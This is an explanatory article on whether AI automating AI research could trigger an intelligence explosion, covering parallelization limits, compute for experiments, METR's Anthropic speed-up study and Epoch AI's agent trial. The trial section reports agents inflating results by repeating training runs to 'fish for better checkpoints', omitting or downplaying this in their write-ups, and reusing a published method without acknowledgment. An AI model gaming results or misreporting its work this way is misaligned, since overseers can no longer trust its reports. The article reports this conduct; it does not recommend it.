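From the first quarter to the last, the copies' combined token output grows 3.7-fold, while the multiplier rises 500-fold. Nearly all of that rise comes from the assumption that each copy becomes a far better researcher, and counting copies can't test that assumption.

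### A ceiling on working together

In the formula, more researchers always help, even if each one adds less than the last. Trammell objects that a project can use only a limited number of researchers at any moment. In one example, no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, then install them, then test them.

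Trammell therefore adds another input, parallelization technology, which covers whatever helps people or AI systems divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is an example. Effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them at once. If a laboratory's tools can keep only 20,000 AI copies usefully busy, going from one million copies to ten million adds no research effort until the tools improve.

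What happens after AI takes over research then depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

| How fast parallelization technology improves | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | Progress explodes as in the standard models |
| Faster than the technological frontier, but more slowly than research inputs | Progress still explodes, but takes longer |
| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster than before but does not keep accelerating |

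This weakens the historical argument but does not overturn it. If software efficiency had grown more slowly than research effort, the loop would fizzle out in Trammell's model too. Eth and Davidson found that it grew faster, but in Trammell's model that does not guarantee an explosion, because human research teams were too small for the ceiling to matter much.

AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs, so Trammell expects the switch to AI researchers could bring a large one-time rise in the ceiling. AI researchers would also presumably not leave to found competitors. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

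Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to find where extra agents begin to duplicate work. METR's NanoGPT study used a similar problem but tested agents working alone, so its results can't be used to estimate the exponent.

### Chips for experiments

The feedback loop looks weaker once chips count as a research input. Eth and Davidson measure effort by the number of human researchers, but companies have also added chips, which ran the experiments behind the progress. Cunningham and colleagues measure effort as a mix of staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers, and weight each input's growth by its share of spending.

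Suppose a third of research spending goes on staff and two-thirds on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up close to a third of model-training costs. If staff grow two- to threefold a year and chips 3.3-fold, research effort grows 2.8- to 3.2-fold. If efficiency still doubles every six months, the return to research is then 1.2 to 1.35.

That is above one, but if the number of chips is fixed, only the staff's share can grow. If AI takes over all of that share, doubling the number of AI researchers raises effort by 26%, which eventually raises efficiency by 32% to 37%. Efficiency must double to sustain the loop, so each round would be weaker than the last. But if better algorithms also halve the computation each experiment needs, the company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, so effort doubles and the loop accelerates.

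So the software-only explosion depends heavily on whether the compute needed for experiments falls as fast as the compute needed for models. It might not if the best ideas prove useful only at large scale, since the company then cannot learn much from small experiments. This calculation also assumes that extra thinking can partly make up for a shortage of chips. If researchers can do nothing useful without chips, the limit is tighter. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how well extra thinking can replace chips, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

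Even AI 2027's forecast accounts for this constraint. It raises the share of the leading company's compute that goes to experiments from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027, but holds the share for running AI researchers at 6%. Giving the AI researchers a larger share would add research labour but leave too few chips for their experiments.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether the current feedback loop is strong enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would speed up even if staff and chips stopped growing. On their rough calibration, this happens if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capability makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents launched. Over ten points, a 9% gain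 per point compounds to 2.4 times the productivity, and a 15% gain to four times.

By this measure the loop is too weak to sustain itself, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger. They also describe how an acceleration could begin and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's computation to zero, overall efficiency would only double. An acceleration could also be narrow. AI could get much better at improving algorithms, where it is easy to check whether a change worked, but little better at other valuable work. The effect on national output could then be small.

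A July 2026 note by two of the paper's coauthors, published by METR (2026), describes how an acceleration could fizzle out. It could run short of data, training compute, inference compute or experiments, or AI's skills could suit only some algorithms or only research. The note does not present the evidence for any of these limits as overwhelming, and it says a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out. It is more a list of ways that takeoff could be slow than a forecast that it will be.

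The best evidence from inside a company came in November. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data on models, compute and staff and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, the models would have improved at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

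The estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot check much of the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

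Even so, the result counts against the strictest version of the compute argument, in which extra research labour is nearly useless without faster growth in chips. Davidson (2026) draws this conclusion in *Updates from METR report*, but adds that the result does not count against a milder version, in which chips cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than before, though still "far from inevitable", mainly because modest gains in capability seem to have added a lot of research labour. Automating AI research could also make progress much faster without causing it to keep accelerating.

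### Is a copy a researcher?

The calculations above that begin with 1,000 times as many researchers assume that a copy can do what a researcher does. Epoch AI tested part of that assumption in October 2026 by asking AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to do everything from thinking of ideas to analysing the results.

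On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the starting method. But Sol appeared to have copied existing techniques, and its method made training much slower. After adjusting for training time and excluding gains made outside the task's rules, Epoch AI credited Sol with 15% of SDPO's improvement. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random differences between them. Fable 5 described the repeats in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Epoch AI's staff had to check every result themselves.

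The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 also struggled, even though they showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging the source, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

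A score of 15% does not mean Sol is equivalent to 15% of a researcher. If 1,000 copies all use the same existing techniques, the best result may still be about 15% of the human gain, and someone has to find it among 1,000 write-ups. If each write-up takes an hour to check, checking a million a day would take 125,000 people working eight-hour days.

The trial covers one research problem, and both models that had not seen the answer have since been replaced. Owen and Bye expect quick improvement and plan to repeat the test. Other evidence points the same way for now. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in late November, notes that people still set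 research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

These findings are compatible with METR's twofold speed-up, because AI can save researchers a lot of time without replacing any of them. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the other half as before, research would go twice as fast. Running more copies of the AI would not speed it up further unless AI took on some of the other half. Epoch AI has begun to track the automation of AI research by dividing it into more than sixty tasks and rating how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5.

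### How much the unit explains

Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff count copies, their speed, and how many more copies each improvement in software allows. Trammell counts only the researchers that a project can use at once. The unit is chips in the argument about experiments and finished discoveries in Epoch AI's trial.

A million AI copies running at 50 times human speed do 50,000 times as much raw thinking as a team of 1,000 people. Research effort rises only about 400-fold if an exponent of 0.3 applies to the number of copies but not to their speed, and research goes about twice as fast if half of the time is spent waiting for experiments. The choice of unit explains most of the gap between the headline figures and forecasts of progress, but much less of the disagreement among forecasters, who all know that 50 million people's worth of thinking is not equivalent to 50 million researchers.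 AI 2027, for example, uses a multiplier of four when its copies are doing the thinking of about six million people.

The forecasters differ mainly over whether experiments will get cheaper as fast as the models do, whether coordination can keep up with the number of copies, and how soon a copy will be as good as a strong researcher. The fast forecasts look too early on the last question. AI 2027 predicts that copies will be better than any human researcher by the third quarter of 2027, but in autumn 2026 the best models could not match a published method that they had probably memorised. The twofold speed-up at Anthropic is harder to dismiss, because it happened before AI could do a whole research project alone.
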